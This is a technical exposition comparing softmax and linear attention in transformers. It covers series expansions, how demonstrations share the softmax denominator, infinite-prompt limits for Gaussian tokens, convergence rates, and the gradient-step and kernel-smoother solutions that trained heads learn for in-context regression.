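Linear attention also cannot represent the higher-order terms, because they are not linear in the query. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) describes what these terms contribute. Linear attention is the first-order term in the series for the exponential. The next term contains (q·k)², which expands into products of pairs of entries, with 2,080 distinct pairs for 64-dimensional keys. These products let a head favour a token that matches the query in two respects by more than the two matches would add separately.

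### Making a softmax layer linear

One could also try to make a softmax layer imitate the relaxed one by multiplying the key-query product by a small number ε, which brings the scores together, and multiplying the value matrix by 1/ε to compensate. *In-context denoising* shows that the first-order term then keeps its size, while the error from the higher-order terms shrinks in proportion to ε and the error from the average value grows in proportion to 1/ε.

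*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* studies a task in which this does little harm. The prompt contains clean vectors from a random subspace, and the layer has to remove the noise from one further vector. The clean vectors have mean zero, so the average of L of them has a typical size of 1/√L, and the unwanted term is of order 1/(ε√L), which is small if the prompt is long enough for the chosen ε. Training alone led to this trade in a softmax layer given prompts of 500 vectors. Its key-query scale was 0.194, or 0.344 times that of a linear layer trained on the same task, and its value scale rose to 1.607, by roughly the inverse factor. With ε = 0.344 and L = 500, 1/(ε√L) is about 0.13. The two layers performed about equally well.

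If the tokens do not average zero, something else, such as a second head, has to subtract the average. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) instead approximates a linear attention layer with several softmax and feed-forward layers. The first softmax layer has all its query and key weights at zero, so it attends to every token equally and computes the average. A second softmax layer does the main attention step, and a stack of feed-forward layers then combines the pieces. The depth of this stack grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens if the error is to fall as a power of that number. The construction proves that softmax transformers can do what linear ones do, but it needs many extra layers for each linear layer.

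### √d as a constant and as a temperature

Without a softmax, dropping the √d scaling only multiplies the whole output by √d, so the ratio between the question's part and the demonstrations' part stays the same. In a softmax layer, the value matrix cannot make up for the missing factor, because rescaling the scores changes the relative sizes of the attention weights, while rescaling the values only rescales the output.

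Inside a softmax, √d acts as a temperature. It divides the scores before the exponential and so determines how sharply the weights favour the highest-scoring token. All the weights approach 1/L as the temperature becomes very high, while the top-scoring token's weight approaches 1 as it nears zero.

In a newly initialised head with d = 64, raw dot products have a standard deviation of about 8. The table compares no scaling, the standard factor and a factor ten times larger, for normally distributed dot products.

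| Divide dot products by | Standard deviation of scores | Ratio of softmax weights for scores one standard deviation apart | Second-order term relative to first | Tokens with a negative first-order weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2,981 | 5.7 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.71 | 16% |
| 80 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.07 | Practically none |

The fourth column gives the ratio of typical sizes, which is σ/√2 for normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ. The last column gives the share of tokens whose scores are more than one unit below the average, which makes their first-order weight (1/L)(1 + sᵢ − s̄) negative.

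The standard factor therefore leaves a newly initialised layer at the edge of the linear regime. The first-order expansion has roughly the right shape, but the correction to it is 71% as large as the first-order term, and about one token in six gets a weight of the wrong sign. Training can move the layer either way. The denoising layer moved towards the linear regime, but in an experiment that *HLA* reports, the scores had a standard deviation of 3. If those scores were normally distributed, the expansion would give 37% of tokens a negative weight. Softmax and linear attention can also agree without small scores. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) obtains a linear approximation for prompts much longer than the dimension of the inputs.

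### Demonstrations and the shared denominator

Dai and colleagues used the relaxed form to split attention into W_ZSL q, the output without demonstrations, and ΔW_ICL q, the demonstrations' addition. Softmax attention has an exact split as well, but a different one. Let Z_Q be the sum of exp(sᵢ) over the question's tokens and Z_D the same sum over the demonstration tokens. The output is

[Σ_Q exp(sᵢ)vᵢ + Σ_D exp(sᵢ)vᵢ] / (Z_Q + Z_D).

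Multiplying and dividing the first sum by Z_Q, and the second by Z_D, turns each into a complete softmax average of its own:

output = λ(q) · (output without demonstrations) + (1 − λ(q)) · (output from demonstrations alone),

with λ(q) = Z_Q / (Z_Q + Z_D).

The formula is exact and holds for scores of any size. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived it for prefix tuning before the Dai paper appeared. Prefix tuning adapts a model by training a few extra keys and values placed in front of the input. The paper contrasts the formula's weighted addition with the plain addition of adapters, small trained modules whose output a network adds to its own. *Hydragen* (2024) proves the same identity for any two blocks of keys and uses it to speed up computation when many prompts begin with the same text.

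The outputs of relaxed linear attention and softmax attention can both be split into a part for the question and a part for the demonstrations. Adding demonstrations leaves the question's part unchanged in the relaxed form, but under softmax it shrinks that part by a factor λ(q) that depends on the query q. For example, suppose the question has a single token with key 1 and value 1, and there is one demonstration token with key 2 and value 0. Adding the demonstration doesn't change the relaxed output, because its value is zero. It changes the softmax output from 1 to λ(q) = 1/(1 + exp(q)), which is 0.5 for q = 0, 0.12 for q = 2 and 0.88 for q = −2.

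The additive split fails even when scores are small. When all scores are nearly equal, λ approaches the question's share of the tokens, which is 10% for a 20-token question after 180 tokens of demonstrations. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) models this with a linear attention layer that keeps the normalisation. In that model, K demonstrations reduce the coefficient of the zero-shot part to 1/(K + 1) in expectation.

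Attention in a trained model is not spread evenly. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, measured it in a multimodal language model that answered 64 questions about images, with eight demonstrations in each prompt. If the question and each demonstration received equal attention, the demonstrations would get 89% of the total. They got 30% on average. Their share fell from 54% in the first layer to about 25% by the eighth, and it differed widely between heads. The question's share, λ, therefore averaged about 0.7 in this model, which considerably shrinks a term that the additive split holds fixed.

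Qiu and colleagues also divided the total change that demonstrations make to each head's output into four terms. The direct term, which is the information the head reads from the demonstration tokens, made up 25% of the four terms' combined size. Changes in the attention weights among the question's own tokens, including the shrinkage, made up 29%. Changes in the values of those tokens, which have already attended to the demonstrations in earlier layers, made up 26%, and the interaction between the changes in weights and values made up 20%. These percentages are not shares of the net effect, because the terms partly cancel, especially the last two. Only the direct term corresponds to ΔW_ICL q. The other three change what Dai and colleagues treat as the fixed zero-shot part.

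It is less clear how much the shrinkage affects a model's answers. *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the demonstrations with a learned vector for each attention head, added with a weight that stands in for 1 − λ(q). On one set of questions about images, accuracy was 59.64% when this weight depended on the query and 57.95% when it was a learned constant. The method of Qiu and colleagues estimates the attention that demonstrations would have taken, and removing this estimate lowered accuracy on another set from 62.49% to 61.86%. Both differences are small, but both methods train their replacement modules, so the remaining parts can learn to compensate for the missing one. A formula applied to a pretrained model with fixed weights can't be adjusted in this way.

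The shared denominator also weakens the idea that demonstrations act as a weight update. In the relaxed form, one could compute ΔW_ICL, add it to the weights of a linear layer and delete the demonstrations. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in prefix tuning under softmax, a standard head cannot absorb the prefix's effect into its own weights. It also proves that no prefix is neutral unless the product of the head's value and output matrices is zero. This fits the example above, where a token with value zero still changed the output.

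Some methods use an additive form on purpose. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) builds on the split into W_ZSL and ΔW_ICL to process questions separately from demonstrations. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) moves the prefix out of the softmax because the balance between prefix and input otherwise depends on the input's length. Even if these methods work well, that does not make the additive split an accurate description of an unmodified softmax head.

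### Properties lost with the softmax

Without the softmax, attention weights can be negative, the output can fall outside the convex hull of the values (the region their weighted averages can reach), and repeating the whole prompt can change the output.

Despite the last property, a softmax layer is vulnerable to other kinds of extra text. A token with score 5 has 94% of the softmax weight among ten tokens with score 0, but 13% among a thousand. Its relaxed weight is the same in both cases, because relaxed weights do not depend on the other tokens.

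The first two properties are not always an advantage, either. Regression by gradient descent needs negative weights, because an example whose input points away from the query should push the prediction in the opposite direction from its label. Lu and colleagues note that a single softmax layer can only blend values, not subtract one from another. Their layer removes the constant 1/L from the softmax weights, so the weights sum to zero and some are negative. Unlike the relaxed form, it keeps the centring and the division by prompt length, and they prove that its output stays bounded at any prompt length if the scores and values are bounded. Models trained with this layer matched or exceeded softmax attention on several benchmarks. Restoring the constant in the first layer made little difference on most tasks, so a network trained without the average value apparently does not need it.

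## When does softmax attention give the same output as linear attention?

Softmax attention is close to a linear formula in two situations. If the scores within a prompt are close together, its series expansion reduces to the first-order part at any prompt length. If the prompt is very long and its tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the output is linear in the query, even when the scores are too spread out for the expansion to be useful.

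In both situations, softmax attention approaches length-normalised linear attention, provided the tokens average about zero. It does not approach the relaxed form, whose output keeps growing as the prompt gets longer.

### The limit for Gaussian tokens

Let K, Q and V be the key, query and value matrices, with the factor 1/√d absorbed into K or Q, and let z be the token that the layer is updating. The score of a context token zᵢ is (Kzᵢ)·(Qz), which equals t·zᵢ for the vector t = KᵀQz. Dividing the numerator and the denominator of softmax attention by L gives

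output(z) = V · [(1/L) Σᵢ exp(t·zᵢ) zᵢ] / [(1/L) Σᵢ exp(t·zᵢ)].

If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, both averages settle at their expected values as L grows. The output therefore tends to

V · E[exp(t·z′) z′] / E[exp(t·z′)],

where z′ is a random token. Apart from V, this is the mean of a reweighted distribution, in which each possible token counts in proportion to exp(t·z′). Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting.

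Suppose now that the tokens come from N(m, Γ), a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ. The tilted density is proportional to

exp( t·z′ − ½(z′ − m)ᵀ Γ⁻¹ (z′ − m) ).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −½(z′ − m − Γt)ᵀ Γ⁻¹ (z′ − m − Γt), plus terms that do not involve z′. This is a Gaussian with the same covariance as before, and its mean has moved from m to m + Γt. The limit is therefore

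Vm + VΓKᵀQz.

Boursier and Boyer credit this formula to Castin and colleagues and base their comparison of softmax and linear attention on it. As the prompt grows, length-normalised linear attention tends to V·E[z′z′ᵀ]·KᵀQz, which is V(Γ + mmᵀ)KᵀQz. The two limits agree when m = 0. When m is not zero, they differ because linear attention lacks the average value and does not centre the keys. For one-dimensional tokens with mean 5 and variance 1, with all three matrices equal to 1, a query of 0.1 gives a limit of 5.1 under softmax and 2.6 under length-normalised linear attention, so a longer prompt does not close the gap.

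The limit has no higher-order terms, even though the derivation doesn't require small scores. The tilted mean is the gradient, with respect to t, of the logarithm of the denominator, ln E[exp(t·z′)]. For a Gaussian, this logarithm is t·m + ½tᵀΓt, so its gradient is m + Γt, which is linear in t apart from the constant m. Other distributions add terms to the logarithm that depend on skewness, tail weight and so on.

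The standard test task satisfies the conditions when its inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. Once the rule w is fixed, each token (x, w·x) is a linear function of x, so the tokens of one prompt are also Gaussian with mean zero. If the inputs have covariance Λ, the key-query product applies Λ⁻¹ to the inputs, and the value matrix picks out the label, then the output in the infinite-prompt limit is w·ΛΛ⁻¹x = w·x, which is the correct answer. The largest label no longer caps the softmax output, because the labels in an infinitely long Gaussian prompt are unbounded.

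### Tokens that are not Gaussian

Suppose that each key is +1 or −1 with equal chance and that each value equals its key. These keys have mean 0 and variance 1, just like standard normal keys, so length-normalised linear attention tends to q for either distribution. The softmax limit for the ±1 keys is

[½exp(q) − ½exp(−q)] / [½exp(q) + ½exp(−q)] = tanh(q).

| Query q | Linear limit, either distribution | Softmax limit, Gaussian keys | Softmax limit, ±1 keys |
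|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0997 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.995 |

With ±1 keys, softmax and linear attention agree only when the scores are small. The table already describes an infinite prompt, so adding tokens does not make them agree at larger scores.

*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for tokens that take two opposite values with any probabilities. When the probabilities are equal, the formula reduces to tanh. The paper also proves that softmax attention over n such tokens approaches its limit at the rate 1/√n, uniformly over all queries. The limit is a nonlinear function of the query, so a layer can be close to its limit without being linear.

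Clusters of tokens cause a similar problem. If half of the keys come from N(3, 1) and half from N(−3, 1), with values equal to keys, the mixture is not Gaussian even though each cluster is. Tilting shifts each cluster by q and also changes each cluster's weight, so the softmax limit is q + 3·tanh(3q). At q = 1 this is about 3.99, while the linear limit is 10.

In high dimensions, softmax attention can stay close to linear attention even when the scores vary widely. If a key has 64 independent entries of ±1, entry j of the softmax limit is tanh(qⱼ), where qⱼ is the matching entry of the scaled query. If every qⱼ is 0.25, the scores have variance 64 × 0.0625 = 4, far outside the range of the small-score expansion. But tanh(0.25) is 0.245, only 2% below the linear value. The two are close because the score is a sum of many small independent terms, which makes it nearly Gaussian even though no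 single entry is. High dimension would not help a head whose query depends mainly on one such entry.

### How many tokens effectively count

The Gaussian limit needs a long prompt, and how long depends strongly on the spread of the scores. With standard normal keys and a query of 3, the tilted distribution is centred at 3, but only about one key in 740 exceeds 3. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains one or two such keys, so the layer's estimate of that centre depends on very few tokens. With a query of 5, a prompt of 1,000 tokens is too short to reach the limit, because the output cannot exceed the largest key, which is typically about 3.2.

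Bohbot and colleagues point out that softmax attention over a finite prompt is a form of importance sampling, a method that estimates the mean of one distribution by reweighting samples from another. A standard measure of the effective number of samples is (Σᵢwᵢ)² / Σᵢwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of sample i. It equals L, the total number of samples, when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single sample has all the weight.

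Applying this measure to attention gives a rule of thumb, which is a derivation here and not a published theorem. Let the scores be Gaussian with variance τ². Then E[exp(s)] is exp(τ²/2), up to a factor from the mean score that cancels, and E[exp(2s)] is exp(2τ²). For long prompts the effective number of tokens is about

L² exp(τ²) / (L exp(2τ²)) = L·exp(−τ²).

| Variance of the scores τ² | Effective tokens out of 1,000 | Prompt length for 100 effective tokens |
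|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 990 | 101 |
| 1 | 368 | 272 |
| 4 | 18 | about 5,500 |
| 9 | Formula gives less than 1 | about 810,000 |

The formula assumes that the prompt contains the rare high-scoring tokens that dominate the averages. A result near or below 1 therefore means only that the prompt is far too short for the limit to apply. The row τ² = 1 matches the score spread of a newly initialised head, and the row τ² = 9 matches that of the *HLA* experiment.

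Linear and softmax attention converge to the same value as the prompt grows, but softmax needs far more tokens when scores are large. With standard normal keys and values equal to keys, the variance of the output around this limit is 2q²/L for linear attention and, for long prompts, about (1 + q²)exp(q²)/L for softmax. At L = 1,000, the typical errors are 0.045 for linear attention and 0.074 for softmax when q = 1, and 0.09 and 0.52 when q = 2. The softmax figure at q = 2 is only rough because there are so few effective tokens.

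### Proven rates

Boursier and Boyer prove bounds for tokens that have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a spread parameter σ ≥ 1. For a fixed layer, the squared distance between the softmax output at prompt length L and its own infinite-prompt limit, averaged over prompts and queries, is at most

c₁ σ⁶ ln(L) / L^(c₂/σ²).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the layer's weights and the dimension. Under an extra condition on moments, the gradient with respect to V satisfies a bound of the same form. For the gradient with respect to the key-query product U = KᵀQ, the factors σ⁶ and ln(L) become σ¹² and ln(L)². The bounds also hold for the ±1 tokens, whose limit is not linear. The limit matches linear attention only under the additional assumption that the tokens are Gaussian.

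The exponent c₂/σ² can be tiny. In the explicit version of the output bound, the slowest term shrinks as L^(−1/(192σ²‖U‖²)), where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector. If σ = ‖U‖ = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, the prompt would have to become 2¹⁹² times as long to halve this term.

The slow rate comes from averaging over queries. For one fixed query, the bound on the squared error falls almost like 1/L, with a factor that grows exponentially in the squared length of Uz. Longer queries spread the scores more widely, so at any prompt length some queries give significant weight to very few tokens. For these extreme queries, Boursier and Boyer bound the output by the largest value and multiply this bound by the small probability of drawing such a query. As L grows, the cutoff between ordinary and extreme queries rises only like √ln(L), so the probability falls slowly.

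The effective-token estimate shows the same effect, though the numbers are less extreme. If tokens are one-dimensional standard normal and the layer multiplies each query-key product by 2, a query z has score variance 4z². The estimate then falls below one token for about 19% of queries with 1,000 tokens, and for about 6% with a million.

Bohbot and colleagues study the same convergence under the name token sample complexity. Unlike Boursier and Boyer, they let the queries come from the same tokens as the keys and values, as in self-attention. Their central quantity is the attention horizon H, the largest score that two tokens can produce when each lies within one standard deviation of the mean, measured in the geometry of the token covariance. They prove that averages of the layer's outputs approach their limits at least as fast as n^(−β), up to logarithmic factors, with

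β = 1 / (2(1 + H²)) for Gaussian tokens, and β = 1 / (2(1 + 32H²)) for sub-Gaussian tokens.

When H is close to zero, β is close to ½, the usual rate for averages, and halving the error takes four times as many tokens. The Gaussian exponent is ¼ at H = 1, where halving the error takes 16 times as many tokens, and 1/10 at H = 2, where it takes about 1,000 times as many. In simulations with four-dimensional Gaussian tokens, the measured exponents followed the Gaussian formula closely over a wide range of horizons. The slowdown is therefore real, although the constants in the general bounds overstate it.

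When H is infinite, each query selects the token with the highest score. For this case, the team computed the exact rate at which the average output approaches its limit of zero with one-dimensional Gaussian tokens, which is 1/√ln(n). Halving the error seen at 1,000 tokens would take about 10¹² tokens.

Bohbot and colleagues also measured convergence in BigBird, a pretrained transformer for long documents. They used attention over about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia or news text as a stand-in for attention over an infinite prompt, and compared it with attention over random subsets of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. The errors fell more slowly than 1/√n, and layers with larger horizons converged more slowly. BERT, an older pretrained transformer, behaved the same way.

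They then fine-tuned BigBird to sort scientific papers into 11 categories and let each query attend to only a random sample of the keys. Full attention reached 86.4% accuracy. With 1,101 keys per query, about a quarter of the total, accuracy was 84.5%, and roughly doubling the sample added only 0.7 percentage points.

These measurements concern how fast softmax attention converges when applied to real text, not whether it converges to a linear function. The Gaussian assumption may fail for real text, because the extremely slow averaging that the theory predicts for Gaussian tokens at very large horizons did not appear in the real token representations. The team suggests that skewness, unusual tails or dependence between tokens may break the symmetry behind that prediction.

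### From similar gradients to similar training results

Because their bounds cover gradients, Boursier and Boyer can also compare the trained models. They consider gradient flow on the average loss over in-context learning tasks, starting from the same initial weights with either prompts of length L or infinite prompts. Their theorem assumes a smooth loss, light-tailed tokens and a training path that stays bounded in the infinite-prompt case. Under these assumptions, for any tolerance ε, the softmax layer's final loss is at most ε above the infinite-prompt model's for all sufficiently long prompts.

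The proof uses the gradient bounds to show that the two training paths stay close together for any fixed length of time. If that time is long enough for the infinite-prompt model to nearly finish training, the softmax layer will have a similar loss by then, and gradient flow cannot raise that loss afterward.

The guarantee is one-sided, so the softmax layer may end up with a lower loss than the infinite-prompt model. It also covers only the loss. The two models' weights come close at some point late in training, but the theorem does not rule out that they drift apart afterwards. It also gives no formula for the prompt length that a given ε requires.

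For in-context linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the infinite-prompt model is a linear attention layer, so the convergence result of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett applies to it with minor changes. Boursier and Boyer conclude that a softmax layer with a suitable small initialization reaches a loss within ε of the Bayes risk, which is zero because the labels have no noise. Their result allows any invertible input covariance matrix. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* had already proved explicit rates, but only for identity covariance.

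The weights in this result suggest how long the prompts might have to be. If d now denotes the input dimension and the covariance is the identity, training with infinite prompts ends with a key-query product of d^(−1/4) times the identity, and a value scale of d^(1/4) to compensate. The scores for a query of typical length then have variance √d, so by the rule of thumb, a fraction of about exp(−√d) of the tokens count. This fraction is 11% for d = 5, 1.1% for d = 20 and 0.005% for d = 100.

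A layer trained on shorter prompts can depart from these weights by using smaller scores and larger values, as the softmax layer in the denoising experiment did. Its match with linear attention then depends on small scores as well as on prompt length.

### Experiments on regression

Boursier and Boyer tested the theory on regression with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance 0.1. For each prompt length, they trained one softmax layer and one length-normalised linear layer with 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent and 128 prompts per step. They started both layers from the same random weights and trained them on the same prompts in the same order. They included the division by L in the linear layer so that the two architectures would behave comparably on long prompts.

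At the initial weights, the outputs and gradients of the two layers got closer as the prompt length L increased. This is a fairly easy test, since scores at standard initial weights tend to be moderate. Comparing the training paths is a harder test because the weights grow during training, but there too the softmax and linear weights were closer for longer prompts.

After training, linear attention had a lower loss than softmax attention at every prompt length, and the gap narrowed as L increased. Both losses approached the noise level, the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. Linear attention's lower loss is consistent with the effective-token estimate, because the linear formula is correct for this task and softmax attention approximates it with a noisier average. Linear attention is therefore a justified stand-in for softmax attention on long prompts of this kind, but their losses differ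 on short ones.

Training was less reliable for the linear layers, some of which failed from certain random starts and had to be retrained with a new seed. When the inputs were correlated (0.5 between neighbouring entries and less between distant ones), both layers still approached the optimum but needed longer prompts. At small L, the distance between the two sets of weights also changed erratically during training.

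### Carrying over a negative result

The Gaussian limit can also show what a softmax layer cannot do. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, study prompts whose inputs combine two kinds of data, such as an image and its caption. In their model, each example has a hidden number u. The input is x = um plus Gaussian noise, where the vector m describes how both kinds of data depend on u, and the label is y = ζu. Both m and the number ζ are fixed within a prompt but vary between prompts.

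Given m and ζ, the tokens (x, y) are Gaussian with mean zero, so exponential tilting applies. The team proves that a softmax layer with any finite number of heads has the same infinite-prompt predictor as the length-normalised linear layer with the same weights, apart from a constant if the values include bias terms. Earlier versions of the theorem covered only linear attention, and the team extended the proof to softmax with the help of AI assistants.

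The best predictor multiplies x by the vector ζm/(1 + |m|²). In the corresponding vector for a single attention layer, the part proportional to ζ is a fixed matrix B times m. For the two vectors to match, 1/(1 + |m|²) must be an eigenvalue of B, and B has only finitely many eigenvalues. If |m| varies continuously between prompts, the probability of a match is zero.

Suppose, for example, |m|² is 1 in one prompt and 3 in another. The correct multipliers of ζm are then ½ and ¼. A layer that uses ⅓ for both predicts two thirds of the correct value in the first prompt and four thirds in the second. If |m| were the same in every prompt, one layer could use the correct multiplier and predict optimally.

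A single layer therefore still fails on this task when softmax attention replaces linear attention, however long the prompt. Like the positive results, this argument depends on Gaussian tokens.

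## Do trained softmax layers learn the same regression algorithm as linear ones?

The algorithm a softmax layer learns for in-context linear regression depends heavily on its number of heads. With two or more heads, it usually learns something very close to the linear layer's single gradient step. With one head, it learns a kernel smoother, which averages the example labels and gives more weight to examples that resemble the query.

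### One head fails and two come close

In an appendix to their 2022 work on linear layers, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single softmax layer on their regression task and compared it with one gradient step at a tuned learning rate. With one head, the layer had a higher loss than the gradient step, and its predictions and sensitivities were a poor match for those of the gradient step. Adjusting the training settings and initial weights made no significant difference. A second head removed most of the gap in loss and greatly improved the match, although linear layers still matched the gradient step more precisely.

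The weights suggested why the second head helped. For each head, the team multiplied the key-query matrix by the weight the head gives to labels in its output. Both resulting matrices were roughly diagonal, and their off-diagonal entries had nearly equal sizes but opposite signs. Adding the two matrices cancelled these entries almost perfectly and left the diagonal matrix that the construction for a gradient step requires.

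### What the subtraction removes

Suppose that a head scores example i as xᵢ·Wx, where x is the query input and W is the key-query matrix, and that it multiplies the averaged labels by an output weight μ. To first order in the scores, its output is

(μ/L) Σᵢ yᵢ [1 + (xᵢ − x̄)·Wx],

where x̄ is the average input in the prompt. The 1 in the brackets contributes μ times the average label, which says nothing about the query. A second head with matrix W′ and output weight −μ contributes the same average label with the opposite sign, so the sum of the two heads is

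(μ/L) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·(W − W′)x.

If W − W′ is a multiple of the identity, this is one gradient step on centred inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues' version of this argument treats the softmax denominator as a constant, so it has no centring.

The cancellation is even better when W′ = −W. Reversing the sign of every score then swaps the two heads' attention weights, so their difference is an odd function of the scores. All even-order terms therefore cancel, and the lowest-order error is third order.

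In the earlier example with the rule w = (2, −1), example inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and new input (2, 0), the correct answer was 4 and a single softmax head returned about 1.41. Two heads with W = 0.1·I and W′ = −0.1·I and output weights of 10 and −10 return 2.99. One gradient step with η = 2 returns 3 on centred inputs and 4 on the original ones. The two heads reproduce the centred step almost exactly, and centring accounts for nearly all of their remaining error. If the key-query scales and the output weights are both changed to 1 and −1, the heads return 2.28 because the scores are no longer small.

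Centring slightly reduces accuracy in short prompts. For noise-free prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions with standard normal inputs, the best centred step leaves 55% of the label variance unexplained, compared with 52% for the best plain step. Von Oswald and colleagues used uniform inputs, so these figures don't apply exactly to their experiments, but centring probably explains part of the gap that remained with two heads.

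The subtraction can be exact with other activation functions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* tests attention that replaces the softmax with ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, two ReLU heads can reproduce a linear head. In training, one ReLU head's performance levelled off well below that of the algorithm it was supposed to imitate, while two heads matched the algorithm after a slower start.

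### Positive and negative heads

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what multi-head softmax layers learn. The team trained single layers with different numbers of heads on prompts of L = 40 examples. The inputs had d = 5 standard normal entries, the labels had noise of variance σ² = 0.1, and the rule was scaled so that w·x had variance 1. Training ran for 500,000 steps from ordinary random weights, without forcing any part of the weight matrices to be zero.

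Training reduced every head to two numbers, ω and μ. The head's key-query matrix became ω times the identity on the inputs and ignored the labels, and its output became μ times the weighted average of the labels. Within each head, ω and μ always had the same sign, so each head was either positive or negative.

| Trained layer | Key-query scale ω | Output weight μ | Score variance for a typical query, dω² |
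|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.50 and −3.50 | 0.08 |

In layers with more than two heads, the active heads had key-query scales of nearly the same size, and the output weights of all the heads summed to about zero. A four-head layer ended up with one positive head, two negative heads that together roughly offset it, and one inactive head with weights close to zero. It made the same predictions as the two-head layer, and adding more heads did not lower the loss further.

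Writing γ for the common size of the key-query scales and μ for the total output weight of the positive heads, the layer predicts

ŷ ≈ (2μγ/L) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x.

This is one step of gradient descent on centred inputs with step size 2μγ. The best step size, according to He and colleagues, is

η* = 1 / (1 + (1 + σ²)d/L) = 1 / (1 + 1.1 × 5/40) ≈ 0.879.

The unrounded weights of the trained two-head layer give 2 × 3.5006 × 0.1267 ≈ 0.887, less than 1% higher. The team derived the formula from a long-prompt approximation, but for Gaussian inputs it gives the exact best step for centred data with prompts of any length. The best step without centring would be about 0.860.

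The measured losses can't show whether the layer centres its inputs, because the loss curves of the softmax layers, the centred step and the plain step coincide. At this length, the expected error is 14.3% of the signal variance for the centred step and 14.0% for the plain one. The evidence for centring comes from the softmax formula, which centres the keys when scores are small.

The exponential seems to matter little for this result. He and colleagues replaced it with 1 + Cx, (1 + Cx)² and 1 + tanh(x), and still divided by the sum of the weights. Two-head layers again formed a positive and a negative head. Their step sizes, computed from each function's slope at zero, were between 0.88 and 1.01. The higher figures came from the curved functions, whose slope at zero overstates the layer's response to typical scores.

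When the inputs were correlated, the key-query matrices of the two heads still had opposite signs but were no longer diagonal. The layer then performed a preconditioned step adapted to the input covariance, as a linear layer does. When each prompt contained several regression tasks and the layer had more heads than tasks, the heads performed several such steps in parallel.

*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026), a later theory paper, trains a two-head softmax model and a one-head linear model on Gaussian regression.

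### Why training makes the scores small

A softmax layer could fit the data with large scores, so it needs explaining why training settles in the range where softmax is nearly linear. He and colleagues approximate the loss of a pair of opposite heads, for long prompts and moderate weights, by

σ² + (1 − 2μγ)² + (4(1 + σ²)/L) μ² sinh(dγ²),

where sinh(u) = ½(exp(u) − exp(−u)). The first term is the label noise, which no predictor can remove. The second measures how far the average prediction falls short of w·x, and the third is the random error from having only L examples.

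Fix the step size η = 2μγ, so that a smaller γ comes with a larger μ. The second term is then constant, and the third becomes

((1 + σ²)/L) η² · sinh(dγ²)/γ².

The ratio sinh(dγ²)/γ² is always greater than d and falls towards d as γ shrinks, so for any step size, smaller scores and larger output weights reduce the error. As γ approaches 0, the loss above the noise level approaches (1 − η)² + (1 + σ²)(d/L)η², and minimising this over η gives the formula for η*.

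At γ = 0.127, the random error is only about 0.1% above its limit, so shrinking γ further would barely reduce it. The exact value of γ that training reaches depends on the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. He and colleagues prove that the limit γ → 0 is optimal for the approximate loss among layers whose active heads share one scale, but they don't prove this for the true loss.

The approximate loss also explains how the pattern forms. Early in training, when all the scores are close to zero, every head returns roughly the average label. Together, the heads contribute the average label times the sum of their output weights. This only adds noise, so gradient descent pushes the sum towards zero. At the same time, it moves each head's output weight in the direction of its key-query scale, and the scale in the direction of the output weight, until their signs agree. The key-query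 scales first grow and then shrink in magnitude, while the output weights keep growing in magnitude.

A single gradient step is still not optimal for the task. He et al. bound its error relative to the Bayes risk when the dimension d and prompt length L grow in proportion. At their ratio d/L = 1/8 and noise level 0.1, the bound is about 2.1 times the Bayes risk, with label noise included in both errors. This multiple grows without limit as the noise goes to zero, because least squares could then recover the rule exactly but one gradient step could not.

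### A single head learns a kernel smoother

A lone head has no partner to cancel the average label. If its scores shrink and its output weight grows to compensate, the useless average label grows too. In the same approximation, its loss above the noise level is

(1 − μω)² + ((1 + σ²)/L) μ² exp(dω²).

With the step η = μω fixed, the random error is proportional to exp(dω²)/ω². This ratio is large when ω is small, because of the average label, and when ω is large, because the head then relies on a few examples. Its minimum is e·d, at ω = 1/√d. Two heads can lower the corresponding ratio to d, so one head has e ≈ 2.7 times as much random error at the same step size. With d = 5, L = 40 and σ² = 0.1, and each layer using its own best step, the formulas give losses that exceed the noise by 0.27 for one head and 0.12 for two.

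*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* first derived this solution and proved it nearly optimal for a single head whose scores ignore the labels. The proof assumes noisy labels and a dimension that grows in proportion to the prompt length. He et al. measured a scale of 0.52 at d = 5, reasonably close to the formula's 0.45 for such a small dimension.

The name kernel smoother comes from rewriting the softmax weight as

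exp(ω xᵢ·x) = exp(−½ω|xᵢ − x|²) · exp(½ω|xᵢ|²) · exp(½ω|x|²).

The last factor is the same for every example and cancels when the weights are normalised. If all the example inputs have the same length, the middle factor also cancels. The weights then depend only on the distance between each example and the query, through a Gaussian kernel of width 1/√ω, which is d^(1/4) at the optimum.

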